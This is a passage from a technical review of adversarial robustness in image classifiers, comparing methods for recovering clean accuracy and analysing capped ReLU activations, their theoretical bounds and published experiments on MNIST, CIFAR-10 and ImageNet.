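| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Accuracy under Yu and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 82.92% | 46.74% | not applicable |
| With dummy classes | 88.81% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| With Wang and Liu's term | 83.20% | 48.00% | not applicable |
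| *Robust Alignment* | 83.69% | 47.94% | not applicable |

The last two methods improve clean accuracy by less than a point and robustness by a little over a point. These figures are averages of three runs, and *Robust Alignment*'s results vary by 0.2 to 0.4 points between runs, so the gains are probably real. They do not always carry over to other networks. On a WideResNet-28-10, *Robust Alignment* gains 0.8 points of robustness but only 0.05 points of clean accuracy, which is well within the variation between runs.

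Wang and Liu added their term to four methods on three datasets at the ℓ∞ budget. Clean and robust accuracy both rose in nine of the twelve cases. In two others, robust accuracy fell by less than 0.2 points, and in the last, clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points. In their best result on a large network, a WideResNet-34-10, clean accuracy rose from 85.25% to 86.76%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 54.78% to 54.97%. The gain in clean accuracy is about 15% of the 10-point gap between the starting network and Zhang and colleagues' standard-trained WideResNet-34-10, which reached 95.29%.

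### One network for many budgets

Hou and Liu tried to train one network that can operate at different points on the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. The network takes the expected perturbation budget as a second input. A small module, which increases the parameter count by 4.6%, converts the budget into a scale and a shift for each channel of the network's internal features. During training, they drew the budget at random from 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, with extra weight on 0, and attacked each image at that strength.

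Hou and Liu's main comparison gives the network the true attack budget each time. A ResNet-18 then has 93.85% clean accuracy with the budget input set to 0, and 45.16% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 with the input set to 8/255. These results are close to or better than those of separate networks trained for each budget. If the input is left at 0, however, accuracy at 8/255 is only 11.68%. Users don't know an attacker's budget in advance, so those who want protection have to keep the input at 8/255. Hou and Liu acknowledge that their network needs the threat level as an input and leave unknown threat levels to future work.

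They also report results with the dial fixed at 8/255, which is the fairer test. The network then has 87.44% clean and 45.16% robust accuracy, against 84.07% and 43.10% for their ordinary adversarially trained network. That baseline is weak. Wang and Liu's ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18 has 82.92% clean accuracy and keeps 50.61% under 20-step PGD. The fixed-dial network does about as well as TRADES at β = 1, which already reached 87.01% and 44.68% on the same architecture in Zhang and colleagues' 2019 sweep.

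A larger version does worse on Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class dataset. Even with the correct budget as input, a WideResNet-28-10 has 21.82% accuracy at 8/255, while a network trained only for that budget has 39.61%.

### Cheaper training

Adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as standard training, which limits who can use the data-heavy recipes. Training against one-step attacks is much faster, but Kurakin and colleagues found that it can produce high accuracy on FGSM images without robustness. Accuracy under PGD can fall to nearly zero within a few epochs (passes through the training set) while clean accuracy stays high.

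In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trace this collapse to the fixed size of the training step. One collapsed network, trained at 8/255, did well on FGSM images at 6/255 but badly at 2/255, because it had learned to resist changes of particular sizes rather than the whole range. Their method draws a random step size for every pixel and shortens the steps when the gradients before and after a step disagree, which is an early sign of collapse. They report that it matches or exceeds the robustness of earlier one-step methods, with higher clean accuracy. They compare it with other fast methods, so the result is more relevant to how much compute robustness requires than to how small the loss of clean accuracy can get.

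Another way to save resources is to adversarially fine-tune only a small part of a pretrained network. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang and colleagues found that 5% of a vision transformer's weights receive 67.7% of the total gradient during adversarial fine-tuning. Setting those weights to zero after training cut accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.60% to 3.70%, whereas zeroing a random 5% cut it only to 39.48%. Their method updates only the important weights. On CIFAR-10 it beat LoRA, a popular method that trains small add-on matrices, by 3.0 points of clean accuracy and 2.8 points under PGD. On the same transformer it also produced a more robust network than updating every weight did. The method reduces memory use but not computation, because each training step still computes the full gradient.

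### Mixing a robust and a standard classifier

A robust network and a standard network make different mistakes, and a classifier can combine their answers. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, mix the two lists of class probabilities:

mixed probabilities = (1 − α) · standard + α · robust

The weight α on the robust network lies between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.75, and the robust network misclassifies an ordinary photograph of a dog, with 40% for "cat" and 35% for "dog". The standard network gives 99% to "dog" and 1% to "cat". The mixture then gives 51% to "dog" and 30% to "cat", so it classifies the photograph correctly.

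An attacker can make the standard network give any answer with full confidence. Suppose the attacked picture shows a cat, the standard network answers "dog" with 100%, and the robust network still gives 70% to "cat" and 20% to "dog". With 75% of the weight on the robust network, the mixture gives 52.5% to "cat" and 40% to "dog", so it still answers "cat". If the robust network had given only 45% to "cat" and 35% to "dog", the mixture would have answered "dog".

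The standard network can add at most 1 − α to a wrong class, while the robust network's lead is multiplied by α. The right answer is therefore safe whenever the robust network's lead over every other class is at least (1 − α)/α for every perturbation within the budget. For α = 0.75, that is one third. Mixing works if the robust network usually has a large lead when it is right, even under attack, and a small one when it is wrong. Bai, Anderson and colleagues found that robust networks behave this way.

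Adaptive smoothing adds a small third network, based on a detector of adversarial images, that chooses α separately for each input. It gives more weight to the standard network when an image looks unaltered and to the robust one when the image looks suspicious. An attacker can target this third network too, and the paper's tests include attacks designed for the complete system.

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) replaces the third network with a formula that transforms the two networks' raw scores. The formula has three adjustable numbers, chosen to widen the difference in confidence between the robust network's right and wrong answers. The table compares both methods on CIFAR-100, using the robust WideResNet-70-16 they build on.

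| Classifier, CIFAR-100 at ℓ∞ 8/255 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Robust network alone | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| Adaptive smoothing | 85.21% | 38.72% |
| *MixedNUTS* | 83.08% | 41.80% |

Both methods trade some robustness for clean accuracy, but at an unusually good rate. Adaptive smoothing gains 2.5 points of clean accuracy for each point of robustness it loses, and *MixedNUTS* gains about nine. In Zhang and colleagues' sweep on CIFAR-10, lowering β from 5 to 1 gains only 0.9 points for each point lost. Part of the gain comes from the standard network, a ResNet-152 with about 91% clean accuracy that was pretrained on a large collection of other images. The robust network had no such pretraining, so the comparison isn't quite equal.

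There is less clean accuracy to recover on CIFAR-10, and each point recovered loses more robust accuracy. Adaptive smoothing raises the clean accuracy of Wang, Pang and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16 from 93.25% to 95.23% but lowers its accuracy under AutoAttack from 70.69% to 68.06%.

Pooling networks in an ensemble does not have the same effect. Hou and Liu tested an ensemble with as many parameters as five ResNet-18s. It had 94.46% clean accuracy but only 20.13% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, probably because fragile networks are very confident when an attack fools them and the ensemble has no way for the robust networks to override them.

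Mixing takes more computation at test time because both large networks must process every image, and adaptive smoothing also runs the small mixing network. If both networks already exist, mixing needs little extra training, and *MixedNUTS* only requires choosing its three numbers. The robust network still needs adversarial training, and the mixture inherits that network's weaknesses.

### Padding images to raise clean accuracy

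Most of these experiments make a network robust and then try to recover its clean accuracy. In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead raised the clean accuracy of a standard-trained network and measured the effect on its robustness. They enlarged each CIFAR-10 image by inserting rows and columns of constant-valued pixels between the original ones. These pixels add no information about the picture, yet the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 rose from 90.47% to 95.63%.

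Robustness to many-step attacks fell, but it was already close to zero. At ℓ∞ 8/255, the ordinary network had 0.07% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 0.01% under AutoAttack, and the padded network had 0.00% under both. The PGD difference amounts to seven of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Because neither network was robust, the experiment cannot show that a gain in accuracy reduces robustness.

The gain in accuracy may also come simply from padding making up for detail lost in the network's first layer. An unpadded ResNet-18 normally does better than 90.47% on CIFAR-10, and Hou and Liu's has 95.09%. The first layer of Bai and colleagues' version halves the resolution of its input, which loses detail in images only 32 pixels wide. Padding enlarges the image before it reaches that layer.

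The attacker could change both the original and the inserted pixels, but almost all the damage came from changing the inserted ones. Because these pixels never vary during training, the network doesn't learn to be stable when they do. Bai and colleagues describe the loss as having steep walls in the directions of these pixels. This fits the older point that each additional input gives an attacker more power.

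To confirm this, they reset the inserted pixels to their constant value after the attack and before classification. Accuracy returned to 88.11% under PGD and 86.25% under AutoAttack. These figures don't measure robustness, because the attacks did not take the reset into account. An attacker who knew about it would use the whole perturbation budget on the original pixels, which standard training does not protect. BIM, a basic many-step attack, reduced accuracy to 60.02% with 10 steps, far lower than AutoAttack did. This also suggests that AutoAttack did not measure the defence properly, since it should be the stronger attack. Bai and colleagues present the reset as a diagnostic tool and do not claim it is a defence.

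## What a cap does to a network, by calculation

Most methods for recovering clean accuracy change the loss, the data or the way networks are combined, whereas a cap changes the neuron itself. Simple arithmetic shows when a cap should preserve clean accuracy, and why the cap's value can matter a lot in one network and very little in another.

### One perturbation through a capped neuron

Suppose a neuron has a cap of t = 1 and an attack raises its input by 0.1. If the input was 0.4, the output rises from 0.4 to 0.5, just as with ordinary ReLU. If the input was 1.5, the output is 1 before and after the attack, so the neuron passes on none of the change. If the input was 0.95, the output rises from 0.95 to 1, half as much as the input. The output never changes by more than the input does.

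The network's output can still change more with the cap than without it. Suppose the next layer subtracts one neuron's output from another's, and an attack raises the first neuron's input from 0.9 to 1.0 and the second's from 1.2 to 1.3. With an uncapped ReLU, both outputs rise by 0.1, so the difference between them stays the same. With a cap of 1, the second output stays at 1 while the first rises, so the difference changes by 0.1.

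A neuron just above its cap is also much less protected than its gradient suggests. At an input of 1.05 the gradient is exactly zero, so a gradient attack gets no signal from that neuron, but lowering the input by 0.2 would reduce its output from 1 to 0.85. A cap can produce gradient masking in this way.

The flat part of the function also blocks the gradient that training needs. Choi, Chuang and colleagues (2018) worked this out for a single neuron in *Bridging the Accuracy Gap for 2-bit Quantized Neural Networks (QNN)*. Suppose the neuron's weight is 3, its input is 1, its cap is 1 and the correct output is 2. The weighted input is 3, but the cap limits the output to 1, which is too low. Slightly changing the weight leaves the output at 1, so the weight's gradient is zero and training on this example cannot correct it. Other examples can still correct the weight if they leave the neuron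 below its cap.

Choi and colleagues trained the cap along with the weights, because they wanted to store each output in very few bits and needed a small range. The cap's gradient is the full error, so in this example the cap rises until the output is 2. If the correct output were 5, the cap would rise past 3, and the neuron would then behave like ReLU and its weight could learn.

### How often neurons reach the cap

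The damage to clean accuracy depends on how many inputs lie above the cap. Many image networks use batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's inputs to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the training images. If those inputs follow a normal distribution, we can calculate the effect of any cap. In the table, the third column gives the share of inputs between 0 and the cap, where the gradient passes. The last column compares the capped output with the ReLU output. Larger weights in the next layer can make up for smaller outputs, but they can't restore the differences that the cap removes between inputs above it.

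| Cap | Inputs above the cap | Inputs that pass a gradient | Average output lost | Correlation with ReLU output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50% | 0% | 1 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.9997 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 34.1% | 21% | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 46.0% | 4.0% | 88% | 0.72 |

A cap of 3 should therefore leave clean accuracy almost unchanged, even in a network trained without it. A cap of 1 changes nearly a third of the positive inputs, so adding it to an already trained network will probably reduce accuracy, though retraining with the cap could recover much of the loss. At 0.1 the neuron is almost an on/off switch, since 96% of its outputs are either 0 or 0.1. A network can classify images with neurons like this, but few of them pass a gradient at the start of training.

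Batch normalization usually ends with a learned scale and shift, so the activation's inputs may not have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction* (Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues, 2019) uses a trained network's scale and shift to estimate each channel's distribution without any images. For a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 2, a cap of 3 clips 10.6% of the inputs, compared with 0.13% for mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the same paper, removing the cap of 6 from a trained MobileNetV2 by replacing relu6 with ReLU changed ImageNet accuracy only from 71.72% to 71.70%.

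The normal distribution also underestimates how often extreme inputs occur. In *Filtered Batch Normalization*, Horváth and Al-afandi (2020) measured the normalized inputs of a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet and found values more than 7 standard deviations from the mean in every layer. Under a normal distribution, such a value should occur about once in 390 billion inputs. One channel in the last convolutional layer exceeded 14 standard deviations on 51 of the 50,000 validation images, and all 51 showed people with masks. With a cap of 3, this channel would still respond to masks, but the next layer would receive the same value for a mask as for an ordinary fluctuation that reached 3. The calculated 0.13% may understate what a cap removes, because the rare large values can be the informative ones.

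### The 2017 stability bound

Zantedeschi and colleagues supported their cap with two bounds on how far a network's output F can move when the image x changes by Δx:

ReLU: ‖F(x) − F(x + Δx)‖ ≤ M · ‖Δx‖

capped ReLU: ‖F(x) − F(x + Δx)‖ ≤ t · ‖**1**‖

M is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, where a layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change. The symbol **1** is a list of ones, one for each output. The second bound holds because every capped output lies between 0 and t, so no output can change by more than t. With 100 outputs and t = 1, the Euclidean length of the change is at most √100 = 10.

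Zantedeschi and colleagues correctly point out that the capped bound is tighter for a small enough t and does not depend on the learned weights. M can be enormous in practice. But the capped bound does not depend on Δx in any useful way. It is 10 both for a change of one pixel step and for replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a truck. It covers every pair of outputs that the capped layer could produce, so it cannot rule out that a tiny attack changes the answer. For very small attacks the ReLU bound is tighter, and it also applies to capped networks because a cap never magnifies a change.

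The bound is also unnecessary if F includes the final step that turns scores into probabilities, as it does in their notation, because the Euclidean distance between two lists of probabilities is at most √2, whatever the activation function.

Their measurements don't support the idea that the cap smooths the network either. On MNIST, they measured the average size of the loss gradient with respect to the image, which is smaller for a smoother network. It was 0.0609 for an undefended network, 0.0244 after training on noisy images with ReLU, and 0.0753 after the same training with a cap of 1.

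### A bound that shrinks with the attack

A cap can help prove robustness if the calculation accounts for the size of the attack. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, calculate the range of inputs that each neuron can receive under any allowed change to a given image. If the whole range lies below 0 or above the cap, that neuron's output is constant, and they delete its row and column from the weight matrices before calculating how much the layers can magnify a change.

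The example has three inputs, two capped layers of three neurons each, and one output. Each layer multiplies its three inputs by 3, 2 and 1 respectively, and the output is the sum of the second layer's neurons. Every cap is 1. The image is (1, −1, 0), and the attacker may move it by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.1.

- In the first layer, the neurons' inputs range from 2.7 to 3.3, from −2.2 to −1.8, and from −0.1 to 0.1. The first neuron stays at its cap and the second stays at 0, so only the third can vary.
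- The second layer receives 1, 0 and a value between 0 and 0.1. After multiplication, the first neuron is again above its cap and the second is again at 0.
- Only the third neuron's path remains, and its weights are all 1. The output can therefore change by at most 1 × 0.1 = 0.1.

Without this analysis, the general bound is 3 × 3 × √3 = 15.6 times the change in the image, or 1.56 for a change of 0.1. With ordinary ReLU, the first neuron would vary, and the same method would give a bound of 9√2, or 12.7 times the change. Most of the improvement in this example therefore comes from the cap. The cap's benefit lasts only while the attack budget is below two thirds, because a larger budget could pull the first neuron below its cap.

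Real networks do not have this structure unless they are trained to have it. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues' bound on magnification averaged 481 million for a standard-trained network and 6.68 for one trained to keep the bound low, with a separate learnable cap for every neuron. The second network's provable robustness came with lower clean accuracy, 70.7% compared with 87.7% for the first.

### Why the value of the cap can cancel out

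It seems natural that a lower cap would restrict a network more. For networks with trainable weights, this is not so, because of a simple identity:

max(0, min(z, t)) = t · max(0, min(z/t, 1))

Capping at t is the same as dividing the input by t, capping at 1 and multiplying by t. With t = 0.1, an input of 0.05 becomes 0.5, is unchanged by the cap of 1, and returns to 0.05. An input of 2 becomes 20, is capped at 1, and ends as 0.1. Nagel and colleagues state this identity for any piecewise linear activation function, provided the points where the pieces meet are scaled by the same factor.

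The weights of a network can carry out both the division and the multiplication. Take a network with two capped layers:

h₁ = cap_t(W₁x + b₁), h₂ = cap_t(W₂h₁ + b₂), y = W₃h₂ + b₃

Here the W's are weights and the b's are constants added to each neuron's input. A cap of 1 can replace every cap t if W₁, b₁ and b₂ are divided by t and W₃ is multiplied by t. W₂ does not change, because its input and output are both divided by t. The new network gives the same output for every image, attacked or not, so its clean and robust accuracy are also the same.

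Every positive cap therefore allows the same set of functions. That set includes every function a ReLU network of the same shape can compute on images. Pixel values have a limited range, so the inputs to each neuron do too, and a cap above the largest of them never takes effect. Rescaling then turns that high cap into a cap of 1. Conversely, a neuron capped at t equals ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − t), so a ReLU network with twice as many neurons can copy any capped network. Because a cap rules out none of the fragile ReLU networks, any gain in robustness has to come from the cap changing which network training finds.

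The identity also shows that the 2017 bound can fall without changing the network's answers. Lowering the cap from 1 to 0.01 reduces the bound for 100 neurons from 10 to 0.1, but if the weights adjust, the next layer multiplies the outputs by 100 to compensate.

The cap still affects training in three ways.

- **Initialization.** Networks start from random weights of a standard size. With a cap of 0.1, about 46% of the neurons in a normalized layer begin at the cap, while a cap of 3 leaves the start almost the same as with ReLU.
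- **Weight decay.** Most training recipes penalize the sum of the squared weights, so they penalize the same function differently under different caps. A neuron with a cap of 1, an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1 has a penalty of 2. With a cap of 0.1, the same function needs weights of 0.1 and 10, which have a penalty of 100.01.
- **Step sizes.** Gradient descent changes each weight by an amount that depends on its scale, so the same learning rate takes two equivalent networks in different directions.

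For the same reason, a learnable cap does not add any functions that the network can represent, but it changes the path of training. Choi and colleagues started the caps of one CIFAR-10 network at 10 and penalized large caps, and they settled far lower. Training and validation errors were almost the same as with ReLU.

None of this applies when the weights are frozen. Adding a cap of 0.1 to a finished network removes most of the signal because the weights don't adjust to it. The same cap also removes most of the signal in a layer whose inputs always have variance 1 because its batch normalization has no learned scale or shift. A best cap found by experiment is therefore the best for one set of weights or one training recipe.

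### RCR-AF and its complexity argument

The RCR-AF activation of Yu, Wang and colleagues has two positive settings, α and γ:

RCR-AF(x) = (1/α) · ln(1 + e^(−αx)) + x, after clipping x to the range from −γ/α to γ/α

Without the clipping, this is softplus. To see this, write x as (1/α) · ln(e^(αx)) and combine the two logarithms:

(1/α) · [ln(1 + e^(−αx)) + ln(e^(αx))] = (1/α) · ln(1 + e^(αx))

*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) had already used this formula as a smooth substitute for ReLU. The clipping is new, and it gives the function a maximum of almost exactly γ/α.

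Yu, Wang and colleagues fixed γ at about 66.7 in all their experiments and varied α. Their most accurate network on clean images had α = 43, which puts the ceiling at 1.55. At that setting, RCR-AF differs from a ReLU capped at 1.55 by at most 0.016, at the bend. An input of −0.1 gives an output of only 0.0003, although they say that RCR-AF keeps information about negative inputs, as GELU does. If the inputs are standard normal, the ceiling clips 6% of them. Their formula gives 12% because it also counts very negative inputs, whose output is practically zero.

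The rescaling identity also holds for RCR-AF. With settings α and γ, its value at x is 1/α times its value at αx with settings 1 and γ. If γ is fixed and the weights are free, a network can represent the same functions with any α, so the search over α compared different scales of a single activation function.

Yu, Wang and colleagues argue instead that raising α lowers the network's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can match random labels on the training images. A family that matches random labels easily can also fit noise, so low complexity guarantees a small gap between training and test error. They start from a known bound for a network with r layers:

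complexity ≤ (c/√n) · (k₁ · k₂ · … · k_r) · (Σᵢ (bᵢ/kᵢ)^(2/3))^(3/2)

Here n is the number of training images, c limits the size of an image, kᵢ limits how much layer i's weights can magnify an input, and bᵢ is a second limit on the size of those weights. They claim that clipping multiplies each k and b by a factor of at most 1, and that these factors fall as α rises.

One part of the factor for k comes from the slope of RCR-AF, which is at most 1/(1 + e^(−γ)). With γ = 66.7, this differs from 1 by about 10⁻²⁹, so this part has no effect. The other part comes from the ceiling. The outputs of d clipped neurons can't have a Euclidean length above about √d · γ/α, and Yu, Wang and colleagues divide this by the length of the input to get a limit on magnification. That step is invalid, because limiting the size of outputs does not limit how much the layer magnifies small differences. A neuron with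 a weight of 5 turns inputs of 0.1 and 0.2 into about 0.5 and 1.0. Both outputs are below the ceiling of 1.55, and the difference has grown fivefold, just as it would without a ceiling. Zantedeschi and colleagues' bound has the same weakness.

The factor for b has a separate problem, because it comes from counting the outputs a layer can produce for one image, but the bound requires a count over all n training images together.

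### What a tighter bound implies

A correct proof that a cap lowers a complexity bound would not show that the cap raises accuracy. Such a bound is an upper limit on the gap between training and test error. If the training error is 1% and the bound is 5 points, the test error is very probably at most 6%. A bound of 300 points is vacuous, meaning that it guarantees nothing, and it is still vacuous if a cap cuts it to 100 points.

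Bounds based on the size of a network's weights are generally of this kind. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes them as generally vacuous and sometimes negatively correlated with performance on new data. An earlier review, *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020), reached a similar conclusion about bounds that also use the network's margin of confidence. It noted that several get worse as the training set grows, although more data normally improves a network.

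The bound can also change while the network's outputs do not. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, give the example of a single ReLU neuron with one incoming and one outgoing weight. Multiplying the first weight by λ and dividing the second by λ leaves every output the same, but as λ grows, a common type of bound becomes arbitrarily large. They also chose better scales for networks that were already trained, which typically halved the bounds and made some vacuous ones informative without changing the networks' outputs or accuracy.

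Small changes in training can have a similar effect. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a ResNet-50 on small pictures of clothing and tracked its path norm, a measure of weight size that many researchers consider one of the best. Changing the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, lowered the path norm from about 100,000 to about 0.1 on the smallest training sets, but the test error barely changed.

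A smaller gap between training and test error need not mean higher accuracy, either. A cap of zero removes the gap but leaves the network with 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. As a cap falls towards zero, rising training error must eventually outweigh any benefit from a smaller gap. The complexity argument cannot be used to find the cap at which this happens. In Yu, Wang and colleagues' experiments, clean accuracy rises with α at first and falls once α exceeds 50, although their bound keeps improving.

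Their bound also covers only unmodified images. They treat robustness as one form of generalization, but a guarantee for attacked images would have to bound the complexity of the worst-case loss within the perturbation budget. Their derivation includes no attacker or budget.

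## Experiments with capped ReLU networks

How much robustness a cap adds depends on which weights training finds, so calculation alone cannot determine it. Three groups of researchers tested capped networks between 2016 and 2023, each with its own datasets, networks and attacks.

### ReLU6 and tanh on ImageNet

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in Inception v3, a convolutional network, with five other functions and trained each version adversarially on ImageNet. Two of the functions were relu6 and tanh. The other three were versions of a function they called ReluDecay:

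ReluDecay(x) = ReLU(x) / (1 + β · ReLU(x)²)

It rises like ReLU at first, reaches its maximum of 1/(2√β) at x = 1/√β, and then falls back towards zero. The maximum is 1.6 for β = 0.1 and 15.8 for β = 0.001.

Half of each training batch consisted of attacked images. The attack took one step towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, with a random budget of up to 16/255. Kurakin and colleagues tested every network on the 50,000 validation images with the same one-step attack, a many-step version of it, and a basic many-step version of FGSM. The many-step attacks took 5 steps at a budget of 4/255 and 20 steps at 16/255. The table gives accuracy in percent, and each attack column lists results at budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255.

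| Activation | Clean | One step, least likely class | Many steps, least likely class | Many steps, basic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 77.5 | 74.6 / 75.1 / 75.5 / 74.5 | 30.2 / 8.0 / 3.1 / 1.6 | 28.4 / 23.2 / 21.5 / 21.0 |
| relu6 | 77.7 | 71.8 / 73.5 / 74.5 / 74.0 | 39.8 / 13.7 / 4.1 / 1.9 | 31.2 / 26.1 / 23.8 / 23.2 |
| ReluDecay, β = 0.001 | 78.0 | 74.0 / 74.9 / 75.2 / 73.9 | 39.9 / 12.6 / 3.8 / 1.8 | 32.9 / 27.2 / 24.7 / 24.1 |
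| ReluDecay, β = 0.01 | 77.4 | 73.6 / 74.6 / 75.0 / 73.6 | 36.2 / 11.2 / 3.2 / 1.6 | 30.0 / 24.2 / 21.4 / 20.5 |
| ReluDecay, β = 0.1 | 75.3 | 67.5 / 67.5 / 67.0 / 64.8 | 47.0 / 25.8 / 6.5 / 2.4 | 26.7 / 20.6 / 16.5 / 15.2 |
| tanh | 74.5 | 63.7 / 65.1 / 65.8 / 61.9 | 35.8 / 6.6 / 2.7 / 0.9 | 24.5 / 22.0 / 20.9 / 20.7 |

The relu6 network classified 100 more of the 50,000 clean images correctly than the ReLU network, about the difference chance would produce. This fits the calculation that a cap of 6 rarely takes effect. The functions with the lowest ceilings lost more clean accuracy, 3.0 points for tanh and 2.2 for ReluDecay with β = 0.1.

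All six networks were adversarially trained, so the table doesn't show how relu6 would affect a standard-trained network. There was also little clean accuracy to recover, since a standard-trained Inception v3 reached 78.4% in the same paper, less than a point above the adversarially trained ReLU network. Adversarial training probably lowered clean accuracy so little because it used a one-step attack, which gave the network little real robustness. All the networks did well under the one-step attack they had trained on and badly under the many-step attacks.

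Under the many-step attack towards the least likely class, relu6 gained 9.6 points over ReLU at 2/255 and 5.7 points at 4/255, but almost nothing at 16/255. However, an attacker can choose the attack, so the fairest comparison uses each network's lowest figure. At 2/255 that is 31.2% for relu6 and 28.4% for ReLU, a gain of only 2.8 points. ReluDecay with β = 0.1 had the best result of all under one many-step attack (47.0%) but did worse than ReLU under the other (26.7%).

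The table does not show clearly that the ceiling caused the gains. ReluDecay with β = 0.001 differs from ReLU by less than 1% for inputs up to 3, yet it gained as much as relu6. The version with β = 0.01 levels off sooner but gained less. Kurakin and colleagues apparently trained each network once, so variation between training runs may explain part of these differences.

Even if the results are taken at face value, relu6 added little protection. The relu6 network kept 13.7% accuracy against a five-step attack at 4/255, which later became the standard ImageNet budget. The average robust ImageNet network on RobustBench keeps 46.7% at that budget under the far stronger AutoAttack.

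### A cap of 1 with noisy training images

Zantedeschi and colleagues used a much lower cap, t = 1, and combined it with random noise in training. For each training image they added ten copies with Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. Their main network was small, with three convolutional layers and an output layer. Drawing noise takes far less computation than attacking every training image, and they presented the combination as a defence that needs little computation and keeps the original accuracy on clean images.

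They first tested the cap without noise, on MNIST, using FGSM with a budget of 0.1. The cap raised the small plain network's accuracy under attack from 73.88% to 87.74%. In a second network with a residual connection, which lets a signal skip some layers, the cap lowered accuracy under attack from 61.88% to 58.51%. Because the residual network did worse overall, they ran all the remaining experiments on the plain one, so the later results come only from the architecture in which the cap had helped.

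Most of those experiments tested the noise both with and without the cap, which isolates the cap's contribution. In the first two rows of the table, FGSM enlarges its change to the image until the network's prediction changes. Zantedeschi and colleagues do not say whether these two rows are for MNIST or CIFAR-10. In the other rows, the attacker creates the images using the residual network and then tests them on the defended network.

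| Test | No defence | Noise | Noise and cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM of minimal size, accuracy | 52.07% | 73.96% | 69.56% |
| FGSM of minimal size, change relative to the image | 0.202 | 0.440 | 0.471 |
| CIFAR-10, transferred FGSM images, accuracy | 51.55% | 59.96% | 55.65% |
| CIFAR-10, transferred DeepFool images, accuracy | 77.76% | 76.80% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, transferred Carlini-Wagner images, accuracy | 77.79% | 76.61% | 74.78% |

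Adding the cap to the noise lowered accuracy under minimal FGSM by 4.4 points, although successful changes had to be 7% larger. The attack was weak. Although it could keep enlarging the change, it left an undefended network with 52% accuracy, so on many images it must have failed or stopped at some maximum size. The network with the cap did worse than the one without it under all five attacks on transferred CIFAR-10 images and under three of the five on MNIST.

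The claim about clean accuracy is harder to judge, because their tables all measure behaviour under attack. The figures in the last two rows are probably close to clean accuracy, though. Those rows cover DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which look for the smallest change that fools one particular network, and such changes often have little effect on another. The undefended network also scored nearly the same on both sets of images. If these figures are close to clean accuracy, the full defence lost about 3 points on CIFAR-10, and the cap accounts for nearly 2 of them.

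Later the same year, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, tested the defence again. They could not obtain the original code, so they rebuilt the networks from the published description. They used their own attack, which predated the defence, without adapting it. The attack looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that makes the network give a chosen wrong answer, with no fixed limit on its size. It succeeded on every image, with or without the defence, so the useful result is the average size of the change it needed over the first 1,000 test images.

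| Dataset | No defence | Cap only | Noise only | Noise and cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.04 | 2.14 | 2.66 | 2.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The cap alone increased the average distance by 5% on MNIST and 4% on CIFAR-10. Noise alone increased it by 30% and 18%, and adding the cap to the noise made almost no difference. Carlini and Wagner note that adversarial training increases the distance by much more. Zantedeschi and colleagues had claimed only that an attacker would have to make visible changes, but in the re-test the adversarial images were no easier to notice than those for an undefended network.

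These measurements are the most reliable ones for a capped ReLU without adversarial training, because the attack succeeded every time, so masked gradients cannot have made it fail. Carlini and Wagner did not report clean accuracy for these networks. The earlier result has nonetheless persisted in the literature. *MeanSparse* (2024), which introduced the operator of that name, lists the capped ReLU among the changes that improved robustness under standard training. The distances in the re-test did improve, but only by a few percent.

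### Very low caps on handwritten digits

Sooksatra, Hamerly and Rivas (2023), in *Is ReLU Adversarially Robust?*, tried caps as low as 0.01. They too started from the idea that small changes grow from layer to layer. In their first experiment, they trained MNIST networks with three hidden layers and measured how much a PGD attack changed each layer's outputs. Lower caps made the changes smaller. This is partly automatic, since the output of a neuron capped at 0.01 cannot change by more than 0.01. With the lowest caps, the networks no longer fitted the training data well.

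They next compared where to place the cap in networks with two hidden layers. When the layers had different widths, capping the narrower one generally worked best. When the widths were equal, capping the later layer worked better for very low caps and capping the earlier layer for higher ones.

In the main comparison, the cap applied only to the second hidden layer. Each network trained on clean images for 20 epochs, and some then trained for ten more epochs on FGSM or PGD images with a budget of 0.1. The test attacks were FGSM and 10-step PGD, both with a budget of 0.1, and the Carlini-Wagner attack without a budget.

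| Adversarial training | Cap | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 98.49% | 41.77% | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| None | 1 | 98.46% | 41.24% | 7.45% | 0.00% |
| None | 0.1 | 98.06% | 68.04% | 39.79% | 5.56% |
| None | 0.01 | 97.88% | 92.37% | 89.61% | 8.07% |
| FGSM | none | 98.26% | 91.44% | 85.12% | 0.19% |
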